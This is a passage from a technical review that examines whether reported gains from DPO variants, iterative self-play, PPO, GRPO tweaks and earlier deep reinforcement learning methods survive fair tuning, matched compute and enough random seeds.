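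But a smaller $\beta$ can't be the whole explanation. On the Base model, the search for plain DPO chose $\beta = 0.005$, the smallest value tried, which still gives a pair with a gap of 100 a weight of 0.38. Pre-DPO beat this tuned run by 2 points at the same learning rate. Across four models, with either DPO or SimPO providing the first run, Pre-DPO improved the length-controlled win rate in all eight cases, by 2.5 points on average. Most of the individual gains are small enough to be noise, but improvement in all eight cases is hard to attribute to chance.

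A further test in the same paper gives an idea of the noise. The team split UltraFeedback at random into halves A and B and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each:

| Reference model | Trained on A (%) | Trained on B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model (plain DPO) | 11.6 | 13.9 |
| DPO model trained on the same half | 13.9 | 14.1 |
| DPO model trained on the other half | 12.9 | 13.8 |

The guided run gained 2.3 points on A but only 0.2 on B. Plain DPO's scores on the two random halves also differ by 2.3 points. The team infers that a reference model guides best on data it has already seen, but the differences supporting this are 1.0 and 0.3 points, both smaller than the gap between the halves.

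Liu and colleagues had already tried much the same procedure on Mistral 7B and found a smaller gain. They used their best DPO model, which scored 16.24 percent, as the reference and retrained from the SFT model at five values of $\beta$. The best run scored 16.75 percent, and the other four scored between 14.8 and 15.2. A half-point gain in the best of five runs is no real evidence of a benefit, and it is much smaller than the 2.2 points they gained by tuning $\beta$ in ordinary DPO.

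An external reference model can help more. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, the same SFT model reached 20.25 percent. The reference model scores 20.55 percent, so the trained model may have learned as much from this stronger model as from the preferences. But the same reference model hurt Tulu 2, which scored at most 7.85 percent, down from 8.5 percent before any preference training.

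Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern on different benchmarks. Replacing the SFT reference with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with DPO raised the average score of two Mistral-based models by about 1.3 points. A much stronger 70-billion-parameter reference lowered one model's average by 1.0 point and raised the other's by 0.5. However, they trained at only one $\beta$, and Liu and colleagues found that a suitable strong reference works best with a $\beta$ of about 1, far above the usual range.

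Removing the reference model altogether hurt performance. Liu and colleagues replaced DPO's log-ratios with plain log-probabilities, without SimPO's length normalization, and the best run scored 12.8 percent with answers twice as long as DPO's. So DPO benefits from having a reference model, even if replacing it partway through training often adds little.

### Data in stages

Kim and colleagues tested sDPO on SOLAR, a 10.7-billion-parameter model. The first stage used about 12,000 pairs from OpenOrca and the second about 60,000 from UltraFeedback. They chose this order because the SFT model already ranked more of the OpenOrca pairs correctly. They also ran a version that divided the pooled data at random:

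| Training | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT model | 69.51 |
| DPO on all data at once | 72.67 |
| sDPO, random division | 72.56 |
| sDPO, easy data first | 74.31 |

The random version still trains in two stages and replaces the reference model between them, but it scores no better than DPO. This suggests that the new reference model didn't improve the score, and neither did a restart, if there was one. The 1.6-point gain depends on the order of the data.

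Kim and colleagues didn't run ordinary DPO on the data in easy-to-hard order. If that run scored about 74.3, ordering would explain the entire gain and the stages would be unnecessary. More than two thirds of the improvement in the average also comes from a 4.6-point rise on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

sDPO had a larger lead on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, with 68.8 points against DPO's 61.0. There is no random-order result for that test, so the cause of the lead is unknown.

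### Several rounds with new answers

SPIN raised a Mistral-based model's average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 60.8 in its first round, to 62.1 in its second and to 63.2 after four. Chen and colleagues tested whether longer training could replace the later rounds by extending the first round for more epochs. The score levelled off after about two epochs, below the second round's result.

This rules out extra epochs on the same pairs as the main cause, but the second round also had a new reference model and new rejected answers. It kept the old answers too, which doubled the dataset to 100,000 pairs. At two epochs per round, the model had processed 300,000 pairs by the end of the second round, compared with 100,000 after the first. To separate these factors, Chen and colleagues could have generated a second set of answers with the original SFT model and trained on all 100,000 pairs from the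 start. If that run had matched the second round, the cause would have been more data rather than self-play.

SPIN, which uses no preference data, also appeared to beat DPO from the second round on. The DPO model it was compared with was Zephyr, trained with a $\beta$ of 0.1. Chen and colleagues didn't tune their own DPO baseline, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a smaller $\beta$ would have made Zephyr stronger, at least on chat.

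Wu and colleagues gave SPPO a more suitable baseline by running DPO and IPO for several rounds too. They report that SPPO beat both on MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and a set of academic benchmarks. They also report that the iterative versions of DPO and IPO tended to get worse on other benchmarks as they were optimized for the preference model's score. Comparing the methods round by round removes the advantage of extra training, so SPPO's lead comes from the loss, its tuning or chance. The result is surprising because SPPO uses a pointwise loss, and pointwise losses did no better than pairwise ones in most of the tuned single-round comparisons.

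Whether the rounds themselves helped is less clear. Meng and colleagues' one-epoch Instruct runs used the same two chat models and similar data:

| Training | Mistral 7B Instruct (%) | Llama 3 8B Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO, several rounds | 28.5 | 38.8 |
| DPO, one round, tuned | 26.8 | 40.3 |
| SimPO, one round, tuned | 32.1 | 44.7 |

These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The two teams' pipelines differ in details such as how they sampled answers, so gaps of one or two points mean little. But one round of tuned DPO scored about as well as several rounds of SPPO, and one round of SimPO scored higher on both models.

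### Do extra epochs help by themselves?

Extra epochs helped DPO in some experiments and hurt it in others. In the Pre-DPO experiments, a second epoch raised DPO's score by 0.5 points in one case and lowered it by 1.1 in another. Zhao and colleagues' DPO scored 5.7 points higher with three epochs than with one, but they retuned it for the longer run. In the Tülu 3 sweep, length-normalized DPO scored 3.9 points lower with three epochs than with one at the same settings. The results most likely differ because extra epochs change the model more, which helps if the original settings changed it too little and hurts if they already changed it enough.

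Moving from SFT to DPO raises the same problem. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to recognize paraphrases. Accuracy peaked at 89.87 percent in the ninth of ten SFT epochs. Starting from that checkpoint, DPO reached 90.05 percent after five more epochs. The difference is about the size of the sampling error, and each setting was run only once. Even a larger gain would have been hard to attribute to DPO without a comparison run that continued SFT for five more epochs with a new learning rate schedule.

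### An experiment that would separate the factors

The experiments above usually change two or three things together. A factorial design would vary each factor separately and try every combination:

| Factor | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | SFT model throughout | Current model copied in at step 478 |
| Learning rate | One decay over 956 steps | Two decays of 478 steps each |
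| Data in the second half | The same pairs again | New pairs written by the current model |

This gives eight versions of DPO, all with 956 updates and the same sum of learning rates. Averaging over the other factors gives the effect of each factor, and comparing all eight versions shows whether those effects depend on one another. For example, a new reference model might help only with new answers, because the old reference model assigns those answers very low probabilities. A third option for the data, new pairs written by the SFT model, would separate the benefit of more data from the benefit of answers written by the current model.

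Each version needs its own search over $\beta$ and the learning rate. Otherwise, a reset could perform better only because the shared $\beta$ was too large. The search should include small values of $\beta$, since lowering $\beta$ may achieve everything a reset does.

The experiment takes 136 runs, with 12 settings for each version and five seeds for each winning setting. Gorbatovski and colleagues report that a one-epoch run takes 3 to 12 hours on eight A100 processors, depending on the model. At that rate, 136 two-epoch runs would take roughly 6,500 to 26,000 GPU-hours, plus the time to write and judge new answers. Their later comparison of eight objectives used about 15,600 GPU-hours.

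## Are differences in data and sampling larger than differences between objectives?

Differences in data are larger than differences between objectives. In the broadest controlled comparison, changing the preference dataset moved a model's average score about four times as much as switching from DPO to PPO. Sampling also matters, because models often learn more from answers they have just generated than from stored ones, mainly on tasks where good answers are rare at first. Some of these findings also come from experiments with tuning problems.

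### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) changed four parts of the pipeline in turn. The starting point was Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model that averaged 56.8 on the paper's eleven benchmarks.

| What changed | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| Preference data (14 datasets, all with DPO) | Scores from 51.5 to 61.0 |
| PPO instead of DPO (five datasets) | 0.1 to 1.2 points higher |
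| A 70B reward model instead of a 13B one, for PPO | 0.2 to 0.6 points higher |
| Extra mathematics and code prompts, for PPO | 0.3 to 0.7 points lower |

The gap between the best and worst of 14 datasets will naturally be larger than the gap between two algorithms, so the first two rows aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses the five datasets on which the team ran both algorithms. With DPO, pairs of those datasets differ by an average of 2.9 points, while PPO's average lead over DPO is 0.7 points.

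Better labels alone raised scores as much as PPO did. Each answer in UltraFeedback has an overall rating and separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing the preferred answer by the average of the separate ratings, rather than by the overall rating, raised DPO's score from 60.3 to 61.0. Who wrote the answers mattered less. Training on pairs from strong, middling and weak models gave scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively.

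Training length confounds the dataset comparison. The 14 datasets ranged from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs, and every run lasted three epochs at the same learning rate, so the number of updates varied about seventyfold. Cutting the larger datasets to UltraFeedback's size removes most of this problem, and UltraFeedback still led the next best dataset by 2.6 points. But the DPO settings came from Zephyr, which was also trained on UltraFeedback. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best settings for one dataset can be the worst for another, so some of UltraFeedback's lead may come from tuning.

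Tuning is less likely to explain the worst result, in which training on Chatbot Arena votes from 2024 cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers.

PPO's lead over DPO is less secure. The team explored several values of PPO's KL penalty but, after pilot runs, kept DPO's settings from earlier work. Training the reward model and running PPO took about 82 hours, compared with nine for DPO, so roughly nine DPO runs would have fit in the same machine time. By the best-of-$n$ formula, the best of nine independent trials would be expected to score 0.7 points above their average if the standard deviation between them is half a point. Noise is another concern, since the same PPO set-up scored 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in a test of batch sizes.

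Differences on individual skills are also larger than the average difference. PPO outscored DPO by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, but trailed it by 2.5 on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead on safety comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena data. On AlpacaEval 2, PPO led by 3.4 points on average, nearly as much as the smallest lead Meng and colleagues reported for SimPO over DPO.

The reward model and prompts mattered more for mathematics than for the overall average. With UltraFeedback prompts, the larger reward model raised GSM8K accuracy from 53 to 58 percent. Using GSM8K training questions as prompts raised it to 62 percent, 16 points above the SFT model. PPO can use such prompts without stored answers, which standard DPO can't do.

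### How implementation choices reversed a ranking

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why DPO did so well in academic comparisons when the developers of the best-known chatbots used PPO. Part of their answer was that a basic version of PPO works badly. They added three techniques to it one after another, using a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on two sets of programming problems:

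| Training | APPS, introductory problems (%) | CodeContest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 38.6 | 12.0 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| With advantage normalization | 38.1 | 15.4 |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3 | 19.6 |
| With a moving reference model as well | 44.4 | 21.4 |

The APPS score is the share of problems solved with five attempts, and the CodeContest score allows 1,000.

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the expected reward. Normalization rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that unusual rewards don't cause huge updates. Larger batches average out more of the noise in each update. The moving reference model slowly follows the model being trained, as in TR-DPO's soft updates.

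Iterative DPO scored 34.2 percent on the introductory APPS problems, 16 points above basic PPO and 10 points below the improved PPO. A team that stopped at basic PPO would have reported that iterative DPO was better.

These techniques don't help in every setup. Ivison and colleagues collected answers in batches of 512 instead of 64 and lost 0.6 points, but trained five times as fast. They still made each update on 64 answers, so the later updates in every batch used answers from a slightly outdated model.

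Xu and colleagues searched more narrowly for DPO than for PPO in some respects. For DPO, they tried several batch sizes, and three values of $\beta$ on two tasks, but they list only one learning rate, $10^{-6}$. On the programming tasks, they trained PPO for 16 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. They stopped DPO after one epoch because its performance was getting worse.

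The consequences are clearest on CodeContest, where each method in the final comparison generated 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. PPO solved 22.4 percent of the test problems and the SFT model 15.2 percent, while DPO solved none and often wrote meaningless code. With a small enough learning rate, DPO would have left the SFT model almost unchanged and scored about 15 percent. A wider search would therefore have reduced PPO's lead from 22 points to about 7 or less.

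DPO was also very sensitive to the data. On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, Xu and colleagues measured how often a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered safely:

| Training | Safe answers (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4 |
| DPO after extra SFT on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8 |
| The same, without pairs in which both answers are unsafe | 80.8 |
| The same, also without pairs in which both are safe | 95.8 |
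| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9 |
| PPO | 99.5 |

The DPO rows use the same loss but span 44 points. The iterative run had more training as well as new data, so that whole range can't be attributed to the data. PPO also kept a clear lead in helpfulness, which the safety score doesn't measure.

Training on the model's own fresh answers, as iterative DPO does, also helped on general dialogue. On a dataset of helpful and harmless replies, DPO scored 0.611 on a separate reward model, iterative DPO scored 0.678 and PPO scored 0.718, so iterative DPO closed about 60 percent of the gap between DPO and PPO. When GPT-4 compared PPO with ordinary DPO on 100 prompts, PPO won 42, lost 30 and tied 28. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

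Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why stored pairs can mislead DPO. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never writes C, and the only training pair marks A as better than B. If the trained model gives A probability $a$ and B probability $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

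The loss reaches its minimum when $b = 0$, whatever the value of $a$. A model that writes A 10 percent of the time and C 90 percent of the time fits the data perfectly, even though nobody has judged C. PPO would penalize the model for writing C, because its KL penalty applies to the answers the model produces. Real language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so this example shows what the DPO loss allows, not what usually happens.

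### The same loss with stored or fresh answers

PPO and DPO differ in both their loss and the source of their answers. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by using the IPO loss throughout. In their offline runs, the model learned from a fixed set of answer pairs. In their online runs, the current model wrote both answers and a preference model chose the better one. They trained the preference model on the same fixed pairs, so the online runs used no additional human judgements.

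The team trained T5 models, mostly with 770 million parameters, on four dialogue and summarization datasets. An 11-billion-parameter model labelled the original pairs and judged the final answers in place of human raters. Online training reached higher peak performance on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The difference was largest for summarization and helpfulness.

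Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the difference between the online and offline runs. The online runs all used one configuration, while the offline runs covered three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths. However, earlier work had already tuned the online configuration extensively on summarization. The team also didn't match total compute. Some offline runs had five times as many updates, but online training also had to generate answers and train a preference model.

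Their best test also controlled for the fresh samples by saving every pair from an online run and training a new model on them with the same loss. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. When the pairs were shuffled, performance fell to roughly the level of ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets, even though the answers and labels were the same. On the fourth, Chatbot Arena, it stayed close to the online result.

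Online training does better partly because its data is more varied and partly because the model sees each pair at the point in training when it would write such answers itself. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the timing need not be exact. This may be why iterative DPO still gains so much even though it refreshes its answers only once per round.

Tang and colleagues built an offline dataset from pairs of high-quality answers written by the fully trained online model, but training on it barely improved the SFT model. Datasets worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model.

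Offline training made models better at ranking the stored pairs, with an accuracy of 60 to 70 percent. The online models stayed near or below 50 percent but wrote better answers. This helps explain why validation loss is a poor guide to DPO's settings, since it measures how well a model separates the preferred answer from the rejected one in stored pairs.

The benefit of fresh answers also depends on the objective. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that trains the model only to imitate the better answer in each pair, training on shuffled online data worked about as well as true online training.

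Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested when training on fresh answers helps. They created artificial tasks in which the reward depended only on an answer's length. They kept the number of answers per update fixed and varied how many answers the model wrote before it started learning from them. When the model wrote more answers first, more of the updates used outdated ones.

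Training on answers sampled from a more recent version of the model led to faster learning and higher rewards when the task rewarded very short answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, but made little difference when the task rewarded answers of average length. DPO trained on the model's own answers beat both offline DPO and PPO on tasks where the starting model rarely wrote good answers. All the methods performed similarly when good answers were common.

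The larger experiments fit this pattern. PPO's lead was largest on competitive programming, where most first attempts fail, and small in general dialogue. Its gains also varied with model size in Xu and colleagues' APPS experiments. PPO raised the SFT model's score on introductory problems by 5.8 points at 34 billion parameters and 2.7 at 13 billion, but lowered it by 0.6 at 7 billion. Perhaps the smallest model wrote too few correct programs to learn from.

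More recent comparisons also suggest that sampling explains part of PPO's advantage. DPO trained on fresh preferences tied with REINFORCE in Spangher and colleagues' experiments. In Li's experiments, offline DPO fell well behind reinforcement learning at 1.5 billion parameters, but not at 0.5 billion.

### Which gains in reinforcement learning for reasoning held up?

A similar dispute has developed over training models to solve problems with checkable answers. The usual starting point is GRPO, which generates a group of answers to each question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

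$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Many papers change a detail of this procedure and report a gain.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested released models with the same software and hardware, using suitable generation settings for each. They averaged ten runs on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and three on MATH-500. These are some of their results:

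| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill 1.5B** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS3 (reinforcement learning) | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| FastCuRL (reinforcement learning) | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B, base** | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Open Reasoner Zero (reinforcement learning) | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |
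| **Qwen2.5 7B, Instruct** | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| OpenThinker (SFT) | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

Each bold row is a starting model, and the rows below it are models trained from it. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several benchmarks, but the retest found no significant improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR clearly improved on R1-Distill 1.5B. Reinforcement learning produced much larger gains when it started from base models.

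Small test sets explain some of the inflated claims. Solving one more AIME problem raises a score by 3.3 points, and retesting the same model with a different seed often changed the score by more than that. Changing the sampling temperature could shift a score by up to 15 points, and switching to a different computing cluster could shift it by up to 8.

However, the retest may be too strict a test for some methods. It plots the reported gains against the spread of individual R1-Distill runs, which has a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME 2024. An average of ten runs is much more precise, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, so FastCuRL's 7.6-point gain is well outside the noise from repeated sampling. FastCuRL also beat DeepScaleR on three of the six benchmarks. It is less certain that the gain carries over to other problems, since AIME 2024 has only 30.

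The evidence of overfitting is stronger for Oat-Zero, a model trained from Qwen2.5-Math 7B. It gained 7.3 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.1 on AIME 2025. DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on both.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that SFT on reasoning traces brought consistent gains. They retested finished models rather than retraining them on the same data, so this isn't a matched comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning. OpenThinker, for example, was trained on worked solutions derived from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, so its success may be another effect of better data.

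In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested popular changes to GRPO and PPO by retraining models under shared settings. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and easy, medium and hard mathematics problems. The effects of most techniques depended strongly on the model, data and reward, which helps explain why earlier papers gave conflicting advice.

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards for each question, while a variant called Dr. GRPO does not. This division changes how much weight each question gets. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model writes eight answers per question. Without the division, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 1.75 for a question with seven correct answers and 4 for a question with four. With it, the totals are 5.3 and 8, so the nearly solved question's weight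 rises from 44 to 66 percent of the other's. Liu and colleagues found that leaving out the division made training more stable and effective on easy data, where nearly solved questions are common.

Another disputed choice is whether to average the loss over tokens or over whole answers. Averaging over tokens helped base models but did little for models that had already been post-trained. In the baseline runs, reinforcement learning improved those models' accuracy by only about 2 percent.

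The same team then combined two techniques into Lite PPO and reported that it beat GRPO and its more elaborate variant DAPO. This claim needs the same scrutiny as the others, because the team chose the combination after extensive experiments on the same model family and benchmarks, and used a single learning rate, $10^{-6}$, which may not suit every method equally well.

Even a method with a real advantage may not have it at every training length. Khatri, Dhillon and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with compute. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), in an updated version, gives their curve as

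$$r_C = r_0 + \frac{A - r_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting reward, $C$ is the compute used, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises.

Two hypothetical methods both start at 0.20, with $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 0.60 and makes half of its total gain in 500 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.70 but needs 2,000 GPU-hours to make half of its gain. After 500 hours the first leads by 0.40 to 0.30, and after 10,000 hours the second leads by 0.62 to 0.58. A researcher who ran only a short comparison at equal compute would correctly conclude that the first method learns faster, but would not see that the second has the higher ceiling.

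This trade-off occurs in practice. According to the survey, longer answers and larger batches raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. Model size had the biggest effect. A larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to match an 8-billion-parameter model.

Khatri and colleagues ran their final recipe for 100,000 GPU-hours on the 8-billion-parameter model, and the results closely followed the curve they had extrapolated from earlier in training. That recipe uses the CISPO loss, which reduced the smallest model in Li's experiments to almost zero accuracy. Whether this loss works at all therefore depends on the rest of the set-up.

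## What did audits of deep reinforcement learning find?

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, who train neural networks by trial and error to control simulated robots or play video games, had much the same dispute several years earlier. Between 2017 and 2021, several teams checked whether reported gains came from better algorithms. Details of PPO's code turned out to explain most of its advantage over its predecessor. A method praised for learning from little data lost its lead when the baseline could train more often on the same data. Many other gains were too small to distinguish from luck.

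### Seeds, codebases and network sizes

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) tested four algorithms on simulated robots, mainly the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah. Each algorithm's score is the total reward the robot collects in an episode.

In its best-known experiment, "Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" trained TRPO (trust region policy optimization, the forerunner of PPO) on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings but different seeds. It then split the runs at random into two groups of five and plotted each group's average. The curves looked like those of two different algorithms, with an average $p$-value of 0.0016 over the course of training.

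That $p$-value probably exaggerates the problem. A valid test on two groups of identical runs would give a value that low only about once in 600 splits. Henderson and colleagues compared the groups along the whole learning curve, where a run that starts well tends to stay ahead, so successive points aren't independent. Still, the experiment shows that the averages of two groups of five runs can be far apart. Most of the seven papers they reviewed used three to five runs, and two reported only the best few of a larger number.

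The choice of codebase mattered even more. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO with the same network and hyperparameters:

| TRPO implementation | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |

PPO scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah. Its lead over the original TRPO code was within the range of noise, but it scored more than ten times as high as the OpenAI Baselines version of TRPO.

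Network size could also sharply lower a baseline's score. Enlarging the policy network, which chooses the robot's actions, cut PPO's Hopper score from 2,790 to 61. Measured by KL divergence, updates changed the larger network's behaviour about 34 times as much as the smaller one's, so Henderson and colleagues suggest that the learning rate or other settings may need to change with the network.

The paper also led to work on how many runs a comparison needs, including *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), which used statistical power analysis.

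### How much of PPO's lead came from its code?

TRPO and PPO both try to keep each update from changing the policy too much. TRPO does this with an explicit limit on the KL divergence. PPO instead clips its objective. If $q$ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and $A$ is the action's advantage, PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(qA,\; \mathrm{clip}(q,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

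The gradient for an action becomes zero once $q$ has moved past the limit in the direction the advantage favours. Most researchers credited this clipping for PPO's better results.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found nine other changes in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or left out. The code rescales and clips rewards, normalizes and clips observations, and limits changes to the value network's estimates. It also uses a special weight initialization, tanh activations and gradient clipping, and on some tasks it lowers the learning rate during training.

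They tested four of these changes in all 16 combinations, using five seeds and searching over learning rates for each combination. Reward scaling, initialization and the decaying learning rate all had a large effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest scores within the tested range.

To separate the code from the algorithm, they then removed the code changes from PPO and added similar ones to TRPO. Each score is an average over at least 80 trained agents:

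| Task | TRPO | TRPO with code changes | PPO without code changes | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

On Hopper, PPO leads plain TRPO by 470 points. The code changes add 423 points to TRPO and 371 to PPO, for an average of 397, or 84 percent of the lead. The same calculation gives 81 percent on Walker2d and 131 percent on Humanoid. The Humanoid share exceeds 100 percent because switching from TRPO's core algorithm to PPO's lowered the score on average.

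When Engstrom and colleagues gave PPO and TRPO the same code changes, PPO beat TRPO on Walker2d but lost to it on Humanoid, and the 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap in either case. These results don't support their claim that the core algorithm made no significant difference once the code changes were the same.

Unequal tuning may have contributed to the Humanoid result. The team searched over combinations of code changes for TRPO and gave it a new schedule for its KL limit, while PPO kept the standard set of changes. The team ran a similar search for PPO without clipping, which slightly outscored ordinary PPO on Humanoid and nearly matched it on Hopper, but scored 13 percent lower on Walker2d. So clipping may still help on some tasks.

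Clipping also limits the policy less than its formula suggests. At the start of each round of updates, the ratio $q$ is 1 for every action, so the first step is the same as without clipping, and its size depends on the optimizer and the learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO's largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit. DPO's $\beta$ has a similar weakness because it affects how soon a pair loses influence but doesn't directly cap the size of an update.

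The audit is now part of how the field teaches PPO. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists implementation details that matter and treats the implementation as part of the algorithm.

### Did the objective matter at all?

For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and used it to train over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They sorted the choices into eight groups, such as losses, network design and optimizers. They then tested random combinations of the choices in one group at a time, keeping the other choices at a strong base configuration. The exception was the learning rate, which they varied for every group because they expected it to interact with many other choices.

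They compared options by the 95th percentile of their scores, which is roughly the score a team could expect from the best of 20 random trials. This gives each option the same search effort.

The choice of loss made a clear difference. PPO's loss was best on four of the five tasks and among the best on the fifth. When each loss had its own best hyperparameters, PPO still led on the two hardest tasks, Ant and Humanoid. Its advantage may be partly due to the base configuration, which was close to PPO's defaults. However, PPO's inventors hadn't tuned those defaults on Ant or Humanoid.

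This result is compatible with Engstrom and colleagues' finding because TRPO wasn't among the losses tested. Unlike PPO and TRPO, the two weakest losses had no mechanism to keep the policy close to the one that collected the data, which matters when an agent trains on the same data several times. Together, the audits suggest that whether a method limits policy changes matters more than how it does so.

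Some implementation choices that papers rarely mention affected performance as much as a new algorithm would. Using much smaller initial weights in the policy's last layer raised the Humanoid score by 66 percent. Clipping the value network's loss, which is part of the standard PPO code, hurt performance at every threshold tested.

The learning rate had a strong effect, but its schedule mattered less than in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments. Linear decay helped on four of the five tasks, with a gain of 15 percent on Ant and slight gains on the other three.

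### What happened when the baseline could train more?

The closest parallel to the dispute over extra epochs and rounds comes from Atari video games. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) introduced SimPLe, which learns to simulate a game and then trains an agent inside the simulation. After only about 100,000 interactions with the real game, or two hours of play, SimPLe outscored Rainbow on most games. Rainbow learns from random samples of stored past play and has no simulator.

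SimPLe's developers did tune Rainbow. They tried 12 settings with five agents each, but only on the game of Pong and with up to a million interactions, ten times as many as in the main comparison. They could have updated the network after every interaction, but they chose to update it after every fourth. That setting was best for the longer training but poor for the shorter training in the main comparison, a problem that also arises when DPO settings are copied from another dataset.

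SimPLe also trained far more on each piece of real experience, since it ran at least 800,000 simulated steps for every 6,400 real ones. Two audits gave Rainbow more updates as well:

| Version of Rainbow | Updates per interaction | Games won against SimPLe, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline from the SimPLe paper | 0.25 | 6 |
| van Hasselt and colleagues | 1 | 17 |
| Kielak | 8 | 13 |

*When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) describes an agent that matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and beat it by about 25 percent after 100,000. The agent learned from 3.2 million stored samples, compared with SimPLe's 15.2 million simulated ones.

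They also used a smaller network, a learning rate 60 percent higher, and rewards from 20 future steps instead of three to estimate an action's value. Further tests showed that update frequency mattered more than the number of future steps. Performance also dropped when they went back to one update every four interactions but made each batch four times as large. That version used just as many samples, so the number of updates must matter in itself. However, they didn't test whether a higher learning rate could make up for fewer updates.

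In *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, Kielak (2020) increased the number of updates per interaction to eight. The resulting agent's median score was 20.4 percent of the way from random play to human performance, compared with 10.2 percent for SimPLe. It finished training within a day, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

The ranking reverses when Kielak's results are compared by their mean over all 26 games, which is about 37 percent for SimPLe and 29 percent for Rainbow. SimPLe's mean is higher because it did extremely well on a few games, such as Boxing and Crazy Climber. These results therefore support the claim that Rainbow matched SimPLe, but not that it was clearly better.

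Kielak ran a similar test on EBU, a method that learns from whole episodes in reverse order. EBU had beaten standard DQN, Rainbow's simpler predecessor, on 20 of the 25 games tested. When Kielak let DQN update four times as often, EBU beat it on only 14. The extra updates removed most of EBU's lead, though EBU still did more training per interaction than the modified DQN.

### How many runs do Atari comparisons need?

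These audits had their own statistical problem, because the published scores for both versions of Rainbow came from only five runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran both versions and three newer algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games. They then drew smaller sets of runs at random to see how much published scores could vary by chance.

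Kielak's agent has a higher published median score than van Hasselt and colleagues' agent, but the larger experiment suggests that the order should be reversed.

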